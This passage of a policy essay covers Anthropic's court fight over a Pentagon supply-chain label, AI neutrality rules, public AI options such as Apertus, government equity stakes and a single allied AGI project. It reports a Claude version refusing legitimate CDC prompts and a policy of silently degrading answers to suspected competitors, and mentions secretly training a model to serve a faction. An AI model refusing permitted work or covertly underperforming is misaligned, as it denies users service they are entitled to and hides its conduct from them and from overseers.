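The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this case depended on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that motives don't matter. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that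 an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she read the word as covering deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

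The two decisions can coexist because they interpret different laws. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors supply, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress itself had described the threats it had in mind. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit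 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The majority had a reasonable concern. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The Pentagon can't test a version that doesn't exist yet, but it can test each new version before using it and buy from another company if the model fails.

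The majority's reading is hard to confine to Anthropic. Every developer shapes its models through training, so the government could make a similar case against any supplier that refuses to allow a use. That would weaken restricted access generally, because a developer is less likely to refuse a dangerous use if its largest customer can punish it for doing so.

### Who decides the exception

A neutrality rule for models needs a safety exception, and the one in *AI Neutrality* is thin. It would let providers refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on government sanctions or security lists. The paper also proposes an exception for misuse, but the draft wording seems mistaken. Read literally, it says that providers need not protect against malicious activity, when it was evidently meant to say that the law would not stop them from doing so. The paper suggests the Federal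 Trade Commission, the FCC or a new agency as the enforcer, but does not choose between them.

The developer has to make the first decision, since an attack may take only minutes. But its interests differ from the public's. Let r be its profit from a customer and g what it would gain by weakening that customer, which is zero unless the two compete. Let p be the probability of serious misuse and L what the misuse would cost the developer. It gains by refusing when

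p × L + g > r.

Refusing a customer benefits the public when p × H > v, where p is the probability of harm, H is the total harm if it occurs, and v is the value of the service to the customer and its users.

Suppose r is $20 million and v is $40 million. If the customer is a harmless rival and g is $30 million, the developer gains by refusing, although the public loses a service worth $40 million. Now suppose the customer is not a rival but has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $500 million. The developer's expected loss is only $5 million, so it gains by serving the customer, although the expected harm to the public is $100 million.

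A neutrality rule with a safety exception addresses only the problem of developers refusing to serve harmless rivals. It allows a developer to refuse dangerous customers but doesn't require it to.

To stop developers from using safety as a pretext for refusing customers, the law could let them refuse at once but require them to give written reasons to the customer and an agency, which would review the decision within days. If the customer competed with the developer, the developer would have to prove the danger. During the review, the customer could keep using ordinary models, but not one with a dangerous ability. The agency could also compare refusal rates. If a developer refused 2 percent of ordinary applicants and 20 percent of its competitors, the agency could ask it to explain the difference. Competitors might be asking for riskier capabilities, however, so the agency would have to compare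 applicants who wanted the same one.

### Restrictions that customers cannot see

All these checks assume that the customer knows about the restriction. In 2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that let it make some answers worse, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic reversed the policy after the criticism. Konwinski, who is campaigning for a well-funded open research commons, objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

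Silent changes are hard to detect because a model's answers vary anyway. Suppose a restriction cuts the success rate on a set of tasks from 80 to 70 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a customer would need to run about 300 tasks from its own account and 300 from an account the developer had no reason to suspect. The tasks would also have to resemble whatever triggered the restriction.

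The draft law would probably have required Anthropic to publish such a policy, because it covers service quality. But its list of practices includes speed and reliability but not the quality of answers, which Congress should add.

Secrecy is better justified for restrictions aimed at attackers, since telling a criminal which request set off a filter helps the criminal get around it. A workable rule could let a developer keep restrictions against serious misuse secret if it reported them to the agency, but require it to tell customers about any restriction that protects its own business.

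## Public options: state-funded computing and models alongside private ones

A government unhappy with the terms on which companies sell AI can create a public option. The state funds and runs its own service, private companies go on selling theirs, and people choose between them. A public library, for example, lends books without taking over bookshops or controlling their prices. Utility regulation would instead impose new duties on the bookshops, and public ownership would make the state a shareholder in them.

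"Public AI" is a broader and vaguer term than "public option". *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) uses it for both public options and utility-style regulation. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) uses it for any government effort to develop AI infrastructure, which excludes regulation and open-source projects without state backing. Under the second definition, a programme counts even if private companies own all the machines, so many "public AI" programmes are not public options.

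### What a state can supply

Governments most often supply computing time. Companies and researchers can buy time on ABCI, a supercomputer Japan opened in 2018. The smallest purchase cost about $1,400 in 2025, according to Sitaraman and Parek. Singapore's national centre gives 80 percent of its capacity to publicly funded research and sells the rest to private users, at higher prices and with lower priority.

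Data costs less to supply because a government already holds much of it. India publishes census data and agency reports for training models, and Britain plans a National Data Library. A state can also train its own models, often for languages that companies neglect, or supply hosted inference for people who lack the hardware to run a model.

Few governments supply the chips that their public computers and models depend on. Switzerland trained its Apertus model on Nvidia processors. Britain chose Intel chips for its Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge because the designers feared that Nvidia's software would tie them to Nvidia's hardware. Intel, like Nvidia, is an American company. China subsidises its own chip industry, but in 2025 its chips were still well behind Nvidia's.

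### Four approaches

Sitaraman and Parek compared the programmes of nine governments, from large powers such as China and the United States to small states such as Singapore, and found four approaches.

| Approach | What the government does | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Gets computing or models from companies | India, US research pilot | Speed | Strengthens large suppliers and teaches the state little |
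| Networked collaboration | Funds universities and institutes, which make the technical decisions | Canada, New York's Empire AI | Uses existing institutions and trains researchers | Hard to reach the scale of private companies |
| State-corporate fusion | Invests in companies and steers them | China, United Arab Emirates | Control over the whole AI stack | Hard to tell public benefit from private gain |
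| Public option | Builds and runs the service | Japan's ABCI | Wider access and an extra competitor | Needs money and skilled staff for many years |

A country can use several of these approaches at once. The United Arab Emirates mostly relies on companies close to the ruling families, but a state research institute built its Falcon models.

According to the paper, public options and research networks are likely to do more for competition and equality than the other two approaches. That is plausible, but the prediction rests mainly on who owns what under each approach. Many of the programmes had barely started in May 2025, so there were few results to compare. There was already some evidence for one drawback, that government commitment may not last. Britain put £500 million into its first AI research supercomputers, then cut funding after a new government took office in 2024.

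### Apertus

Switzerland has the best-documented public model. The Swiss AI Initiative began in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour) on Alps, a national supercomputer with over 10,000 Nvidia chips. The ETH Board, which oversees the two federal institutes of technology, added 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

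About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and some 80 others contributed. The largest version has 70 billion parameters. Its final training run took 6 million GPU-hours, and the whole project took perhaps 10 million. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) value this computing time at $36 to $100 million, assuming a commercial price of $6 to $10 per GPU-hour. At the price of about $1.50 that Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) assume in *Airbus for AI*, it would be worth $9 to $15 million.

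Even $100 million is small by private standards. Anthropic spent about 40 times as much on training in 2025, and the four biggest spenders on AI infrastructure together spend $100 million in little more than an hour.

The team followed stricter rules than most companies do. It published its data and code, and removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training. But some companies now pay for content and the team doesn't, so the gap in data quality between them could widen.

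When Apertus came out in September 2025, it scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored over 92 percent. Sanders and Schneier compare Apertus with the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), a developer at the Swiss company Artificialy says Apertus was around two years behind the best American models at launch. The best commercial open-weight models trail by only about four months on Epoch AI's general index.

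A year later, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that a Basel news site, Bajour, runs it on a local machine to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Singapore has built a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Apertus.

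Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 of the model, released in July 2026, gave more useful answers and was more likely to respond that it had no answer, but it still kept to its sources less reliably than commercial models. Liip had not used Apertus for any client by September. The model is also worse than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks, and version 2.0 is not due until 2027.

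Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus has done reasonably well by that standard, since it offers something Ticino and Singapore wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere, but it does not show that a small country can build a substitute for ChatGPT.

### Renting instead of building

India chose to rent computing capacity, which was much quicker than building a data centre. By early 2025 its AI mission had arranged access to more than 18,000 AI chips from ten companies, which offer approved users a discount for an initial three years. The companies will still own the machines when the contracts end. The government also planned to use the cheapest bidders first, and critics feared that these bidders would supply chips near the end of their useful lives.

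The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot to give researchers computing, data and tools. In November 2024 it offered 36 kinds of resource. Private companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, supplied 16 of these, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided access to their models. Sitaraman and Pascal object that a programme so dependent on the industry isn't truly public. The donations save public money, but a donor can stop giving, and researchers who learn on one company's tools may keep using them. Congress had not made the programme permanent by May 2025.

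### Does a public service widen access?

Supporters of a public option argue that it gives more people access to AI, holds down private companies' prices, and builds expertise within government.

Wider access is the best-supported benefit of public options, at least for computing. Thousands of research groups have used Japan's ABCI. A university team without a large grant can't rent thousands of chips at commercial rates, so its project may depend on publicly funded computing time.

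Public models have so far widened access for fairly specific groups. About 40 percent of the Apertus training data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects. An office with confidential documents can also run the model on its own machines. Most people gain less, because they can already use better chatbots for free. Apertus averaged roughly 330,000 downloads a month in its first year, about a twentieth as many as one small Llama model had in January 2026.

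### Does it restrain private companies?

A public service can hold down private prices only if customers would actually switch to it. Let c be the price of the public service and g the extra amount that a customer would pay for the private one because it is better. The private company can then charge up to

c + g

before the customer leaves. If the public service costs $2 and the private one is worth $5 more, the limit is $7. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages, so for that job g may be close to zero. For a coding agent it is much larger, and the public model has almost no effect on the price.

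Customers can also download DeepSeek V4-Pro for free. It is much more capable than Apertus and already limits what closed developers can charge for many tasks. A public model lowers that limit further only where it offers better value, and Apertus is very unlikely to have changed the price of any leading commercial model. Public computing may do more to lower prices. India's subsidised rates were below the world price, and Sitaraman and Parek note that other clients of the companies supplying the computing may start asking for similar terms.

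Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, hope public models will put pressure on companies' conduct as well as their prices. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they describe a public model as a baseline that companies must match or beat, and credit Apertus with much better transparency and respect for copyright. AI Singapore and Bajour both chose Apertus partly for its openness. But such customers are still few, and there is little sign that the leading laboratories have become more open to win them back.

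### Does it build expertise in the state?

Sitaraman and Pascal expect a "virtuous cycle", in which public employees who can build AI systems also get better at judging what contractors offer. Britain's decision about Dawn is a small example, since it took technical knowledge to see how Nvidia's software could limit later purchases.

The expertise behind Apertus is in universities, and the scientists want to keep their distance from politicians. They wrote the charter of values that guided part of the training themselves, then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents and found 97 percent average agreement with its principles. Sanders and Schneier point out that citizens have less control over Apertus than they might expect to have over a public water or electricity company. Keeping away from politicians protects the scientists from interference, but it also means that a civil servant buying software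 in Bern may learn little from their work.

Such knowledge can also come from testing models that others have trained, which is how Britain's AI Security Institute has become one of the best judges of frontier models. So the third premise is true, but it supports hiring skilled people more than building any particular public model.

### Lockwood's critique

Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, wrote blunt notes on Sitaraman and Pascal's paper. His main objections concern staffing, cost and the success of existing partnerships.

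Lockwood calls it absurd to expect "more affordable mission-driven staff" in AI, because private laboratories pay so much more. People the government trains will leave unless it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a culture that supports its best performers. Lockwood also argues that the public-interest applications the paper describes are only a small part of the system. Most of the money would go on duplicating data centres and models that companies have already built, which is "really expensive, even by government standards". America's national laboratories already run some of the world's best supercomputers with the help of contractors, so the state does not need to own every layer.

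Apertus weakens the objection about staff. Swiss public universities found 20 capable researchers, helped by a powerful computer and the freedom to publish, but a ministry might not have been able to. Lockwood would have predicted the two-year gap, though, and the spending figures make the objection about cost stronger today.

The best reply is that a public option does not need to match the frontier. Sanders and Schneier ask only for a competitive baseline, and a town library can be worth having even if it is much smaller than a national one. But without a model at or near the frontier, a public option would lose important benefits that Sitaraman and Pascal claim for it, such as public employees encountering dangerous new abilities before companies do.

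Lockwood also asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product over a political or policy difference with the US government. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is now a partial example, although Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude for most uses. A public model would have given the Pentagon an alternative only if it had been good enough to replace Claude, and a model like Apertus would not have been.

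### Hosting models that others have trained

A government can avoid most of the cost that worries Lockwood by running an open-weight model instead of training one. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility, which calls itself a public library for AI, has run such models on a small scale since September 2025. Anyone can use Apertus on its website, and developers can connect their applications to it for a small fee. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced that version 1.5 was available there on the day of its release. The service has also hosted Spain's ALIA and the European model EuroLLM.

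Charitable foundations have funded the Utility, and its computing donors have included public bodies in Switzerland, Australia, Germany and Singapore, as well as Amazon's cloud division. It is therefore not yet strictly a public option. It has considered advertising, usage fees and subscriptions to cover its costs. A public service that depended on advertising would have the same reason as a private one to keep people on the site.

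A state could pay for hosting directly and choose a stronger model, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro. The minimum hardware for even the large Kimi K3 costs only about $280,000. For $100 million, the highest estimate of Apertus's cost, a government could buy about 350 such systems, excluding electricity and staff. Each would serve a limited number of people, but with a far better model.

The government would know much less about how its model was built, and it would depend on foreign companies to keep publishing. Singapore, which has faced this choice, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to adapting open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, whose training data is secret. It later added the version built on Apertus. Using several models limits the risk, because a host can replace one without rebuilding the whole service.

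### An "Airbus for AI"

*Airbus for AI*, published in August 2025, starts from the failure of separate national efforts, describing a fragmented set of publicly funded models that nobody was really using. A country that spends $30 million on a model or $500 million on a data centre cannot compete with the leading American and Chinese laboratories. If it supports a private company instead, a foreign buyer may take that company over, as the American chip company AMD did with Finland's Silo AI.

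The proposal would bring together middle powers such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in one Public AI Company. It follows the example of Airbus, which France and Germany created to compete with American aircraft makers, and which Britain and Spain later joined. The shared company would train the base models, pool computing and sell access through a single API. National members, which could be public laboratories or companies such as Mistral, would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres.

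Tan, Jackson and colleagues would start with two laboratories and ten people, working for three months on existing open models with about $150,000 of computing. They reject permanent national quotas for contributions and want milestones, with a planned shutdown if the company misses them. These precautions are sensible because national rivalries have damaged other joint projects, including the European cloud project Gaia-X.

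One proposal for countries to build a frontier model together puts the price of a leading model at $2 billion, or $200 million each for ten countries. They could afford that once, but Anthropic spent twice the $2 billion on training in 2025 alone. Unlike an aircraft type, which airlines fly for decades, a model can fall behind within months, so the countries would have to pay repeatedly and make decisions quickly. The proposal's prediction that such a group would "immediately become a global contender" looks too optimistic.

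The joint company would also need customers as well as scale. In July 2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in France, its home country. Government promises to buy the joint company's services might therefore help as much as shared training. They could also protect a poor product, so the proposal calls for leaders to choose products to suit customers rather than politicians.

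Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" as a practical alternative to national self-sufficiency. A country would list what it depends on at each layer, buy from several suppliers and insist on standards that let it switch between them. This costs much less than a joint laboratory and protects against the loss of one supplier, but not against several withdrawing at once. A country could combine the two approaches, since the Public AI Company would be one more supplier.

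### A public cloud after a crash

A collapse in AI investment would make some public computing cheaper. If a company went bankrupt after borrowing heavily to build data centres, a government could buy them from its creditors and run them as a public cloud. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan list a collapsing bubble as one of the futures in which middle powers would do best to work together, and they want those countries to expand shared hosting.

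Suppose a data centre cost $1 billion, of which $650 million went on servers that last six years. A government that bought it after three years for $250 million would have a bargain. Three years later it would need new servers, which would cost $650 million at the same prices. It would also have to pay for electricity and staff throughout, so the low purchase price would reduce only the initial cost.

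A crash would also leave many private data centres half empty and push rents down, so a government that only needed computing for a year or two could rent it cheaply. Buying makes more sense for buildings and power connections, which last for decades. Buying could also keep those assets from the largest cloud companies, which would probably be among the few private buyers with money to spend. Bankruptcy sales can move quickly, so a government that wanted the option to buy would need legal authority, a budget and people able to run a data centre in place before the crash.

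## Public ownership and the single joint project

"Nationalisation" can mean at least three things. A government can take a minority share in an AI company and collect part of the gains, take control of particular decisions without owning the company, or buy the whole company and run it. The American debate in 2026 has mixed these together, so people with different aims have seemed to want the same thing.

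| Arrangement | What the state gets | What private owners keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share | Part of the company's gains | Nearly all decisions | OpenAI's reported offer of 5 percent |
| Control without ownership | A veto over certain decisions | The profits and everyday management | The "golden share" in US Steel |
| Full ownership | All the profits, losses and decisions | Nothing | A state laboratory that replaced OpenAI (hypothetical) |

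US Steel gave the government a golden share to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets officials veto plant closures and certain other decisions (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). A golden share in an AI company might let officials veto a sale to foreign buyers or the publication of model weights. But a government can control a company without holding a share. In June 2026, for example, the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them less than three weeks later.

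### OpenAI's 5 percent and Senator Sanders's 50

OpenAI first suggested a government stake to the White House in 2025. The idea got wide attention in June 2026, when President Trump told reporters that it could become almost a partnership with the American public and make people rich. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that stakes of 1 to 5 percent were under discussion. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered 5 percent, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Tom's Hardware adds that Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

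The government already owns shares in other companies. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), a podcast from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, counts 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth more than all of them were when announced. The best known is a roughly 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, whose shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July. The government paid for it with money Congress had already approved for chip subsidies. No such money exists for AI laboratories, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) says a deal with them would probably need a new act of Congress.

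A 5 percent share would provide only a small payment to each person. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, the OpenAI stake would produce about $2.1 billion, or $6 per American. A 5 percent stake in Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion in July, and adding it would raise the payment to about $13.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a share ten times as large. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would make companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales hand over half their stock. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* values that stock at $7 trillion, enough to pay each person just over $1,000 a year. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic together was worth about $0.9 trillion at the valuations above, so the other $6 trillion would have to come from data centres, computing infrastructure and robotics, which the bill also covers.

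Sanders wants control as well as income. The president would nominate a commission of seven from a list supplied by Congress, and the commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. But the two aims conflict. Many AI companies spend their profits instead of paying dividends. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute expects no normal dividends "for a very long time". Without dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make its payments. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its share of a company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in ten years, and it would lose votes as a result.

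The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

The smaller proposal has also moved slowly. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted any shares to go into Trump Accounts, a new kind of savings account for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). On 1 October, three months after news of OpenAI's offer, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI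 and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported Trump's latest answer: "I might. Maybe I could do that".

### When the shareholder is also the regulator

A government that owns part of a company loses money when its own rules reduce the company's value. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5 percent share would lose about $4.3 billion, and one with a 50 percent share would lose about $43 billion.

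A 5 percent share is unlikely to make the federal government much more lenient toward OpenAI, because the government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent and so will have a much larger interest in the company's success once it is profitable. But the tax applies to every company on the same terms, while a share in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic when they award contracts or review models. Altman's plan for equal shares in all the leading laboratories would remove most of that bias, though not the bias against a newcomer outside the fund.

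A public owner with half of every developer would lose money when the developers cut prices to compete. According to a summary of Sanders's bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission would have to promote both fair competition and financial solvency. A price war would help competition but hurt solvency. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* similarly warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives.

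Regulators could also use their powers to obtain shares. Altman reportedly raised the 5 percent offer with Lutnick and Bessent, who also took part in the talks over the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Altman told CNBC that the company made "many changes" during those talks (Fortune, 2026). News of the offer came days after Washington delayed the model. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes the plan as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. The timing doesn't prove that, since OpenAI had proposed a stake a year earlier. Still, a company would find it hard to refuse officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

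Congress could prevent much of this by setting the size of the share in law, so that nobody negotiates it company by company. It could also make the shares non-voting and give them to a fund whose managers have no part in approving models.

### What the arguments for ownership support

Taimur Baig, chief economist at the Singapore bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, have argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, sets out their case before answering it. Baig and Annett argue that advanced AI could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, and that states already control nuclear technology because it has both peaceful and destructive uses. They worry that a handful of companies will turn economic power into political power. They also think the public deserves a return because it paid for much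 of the early research and produced the data.

These three arguments support different arrangements. If the public deserves a return, a minority share or a tax can provide it. The danger of misuse is a reason to control what the most capable models do and who gets them, but collecting dividends would not give the state that control. Only the worry about political power seems to call for full ownership, which may backfire because it moves the power to whoever runs the government.

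Khanna would keep the state as a referee and have it set up places to test new tools safely. He thinks state laboratories would probably be slower and less capable. He rejects the nuclear comparison because inspectors can guard uranium, while code has already spread to millions of laptops, though he accepts that the comparison has some force for frontier models.

The nuclear comparison may be stronger than Khanna allows. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the hardware for frontier training is harder to obtain than nuclear equipment. Each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A state can therefore monitor who trains a frontier model. But Khanna is right about what happens after the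 weights are public, and open-weight models now follow the frontier within months, so controlling training delays the spread of frontier capabilities only for a limited time.

Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and the "soft" kind, which includes equity stakes and profit sharing. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets discover which ideas work, and that a government which co-owned AI systems would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. This is a good argument against a state monopoly but a much weaker one against a passive 5 percent share, which requires no decisions about technology, unless officials use the share to make further demands. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation, which could raise the same money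 without giving the government a reason to favour particular companies.

### The plan for one allied project

A government that owned several laboratories could let them go on competing or merge them into a single project. Supporters of a merger argue that a single project would remove the race between developers, protect model weights better, avoid paying for the same work several times, and be easier to hold to account.

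Belfield's paper, written in September 2024 and posted publicly in July 2025, describes such a project as the last of four institutions. Governments would first require risk assessments before large training runs. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check that each country enforced its rules. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that passed those checks could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together with private companies, in heavily protected facilities.

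The project would grow in stages. The partners would agree on a pilot, run it, and increase their investment according to the results. They would then merge the remaining projects into it and seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects the joint project to be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single large company or country.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, was more doubtful. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. Forethought considers the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

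### Fewer rivals at home, more hurry abroad

A single project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to release a model before testing it. Forethought accepts this but expects the effect to be modest. Teams inside the project might race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Rivalry can also improve safety, for example when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

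The effect on China is harder to predict. If merging gave the United States a longer lead, the country could use more of that lead to work on safety. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps faster.

Suppose the United States needs 24 more months to reach some dangerous capability and China needs 30, so the American lead is six months. If merging American projects makes their work 25 percent faster, the United States gets there in 19.2 months and its lead grows to 10.8 months. If China also becomes 25 percent faster, it arrives in 24 months. The American lead is then only 4.8 months, shorter than before the merger, and both countries reach the capability sooner. In this example, a Chinese speed-up of about 19 percent is enough to bring the lead back to six months.

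Merging the laboratories might not speed up American AI work. Bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas could slow it down, and China might try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips. A slower project would leave more time for safety work if China did not overtake it. But a government that had merged its laboratories to beat China would find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

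Belfield's plan partly addresses this problem, since it ends in agreements with adversaries and would deny advanced chips to countries that refused inspection. But if a large allied project appeared before any such agreement, Beijing would see it as an attempt to win, whatever its founders intended.

### Guarding one set of weights

One project would have fewer security systems to defend, and it could use the government's best protection. When Belfield wrote, no private company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A developer at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a capable state takes a higher level.

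If each of n projects has an independent probability q of losing its weights to thieves in a year, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If four projects each run an independent 10 percent risk of theft, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is about 34 percent. A single project would therefore be safer even if thieves were three times as likely to succeed against it as against any one of the four. However, assuming independence overstates the single project's advantage. Laboratories that share cloud providers and face the same spies will often share a weakness, which makes the combined risk of four projects lower than 34 percent.

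Forethought also expects a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks, because its weights would be worth more. A very large project might have more people and buildings to secure than several small ones. Forethought suggests that merging projects is more likely to prevent theft by ordinary criminals than theft by China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal the weights.

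A government could protect AI companies without merging them, by providing security to several laboratories or requiring them to meet a high standard before training their next model. This would cost more than guarding one site, but the companies could pay much of the bill. Even a perfectly guarded Western project wouldn't keep dangerous capabilities private for long if Chinese companies kept publishing their models' weights.

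### Paying once

A merged project would pay for training only once, which is the saving predicted by the natural monopoly argument. But under most plans for a single project, it would spend that saving on a bigger training run to get ahead of China. The project can't use the same pooled computers to go faster and also save money by doing without them, so supporters should not count both benefits in full.

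The combined computing capacity would also be smaller than one might expect. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a project merging the five best-resourced developers would have at most three to five times the capacity that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025, and much of that combined capacity is used to answer customers' requests.

Belfield expected training runs to need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, more than almost any company could afford, which would make a public partnership attractive as a source of money. Private companies and their investors have since proved willing to spend on that scale. If they stopped, a joint project might be the only way to fund the next generation of models, but at present there is no shortage of private money to justify one.

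### Who would expose its mistakes

A public project would answer to elected governments, and auditors could inspect it without a company's permission. That is an advantage over a private laboratory whose contracts and test results are secret. But governments also keep secrets, and they would keep many about a project with military uses.

AI developers currently inspect some of their rivals' models. Anthropic's researchers, for example, tested the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and published the results, which Zhipu had little reason to do itself. If all the experts on frontier models worked for one project, few people outside it could check its claims or notice that someone had secretly trained a model to serve a faction. This danger would matter most if someone tried to seize power.

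Competing companies can also refuse a government. Anthropic declined to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and sued the Pentagon over the punishment that followed. A manager in a state project who objected to a use could complain or resign, but could not withhold the model.

Forethought considers ways to soften the monopoly. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The founding law could restrict the project's activities, for instance by banning political lobbying, and require it to disclose its capabilities. These measures would help, but the government could later reverse them. The project would also lose very little if it stopped selling its best model, because its customers, unlike a private laboratory's, could not switch to a rival.

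### Intelsat as a precedent

An allied project could make such rules harder to repeal by giving other countries a vote. The most detailed precedent is Intelsat, which built the first worldwide communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it is in some ways a better model than the more familiar CERN or Manhattan Project, because communications satellites were mainly a commercial technology that also mattered strategically.

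A joint project can move quickly. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system and used competitive bidding to choose the companies that built it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in time for the broadcast of the 1969 moon landing.

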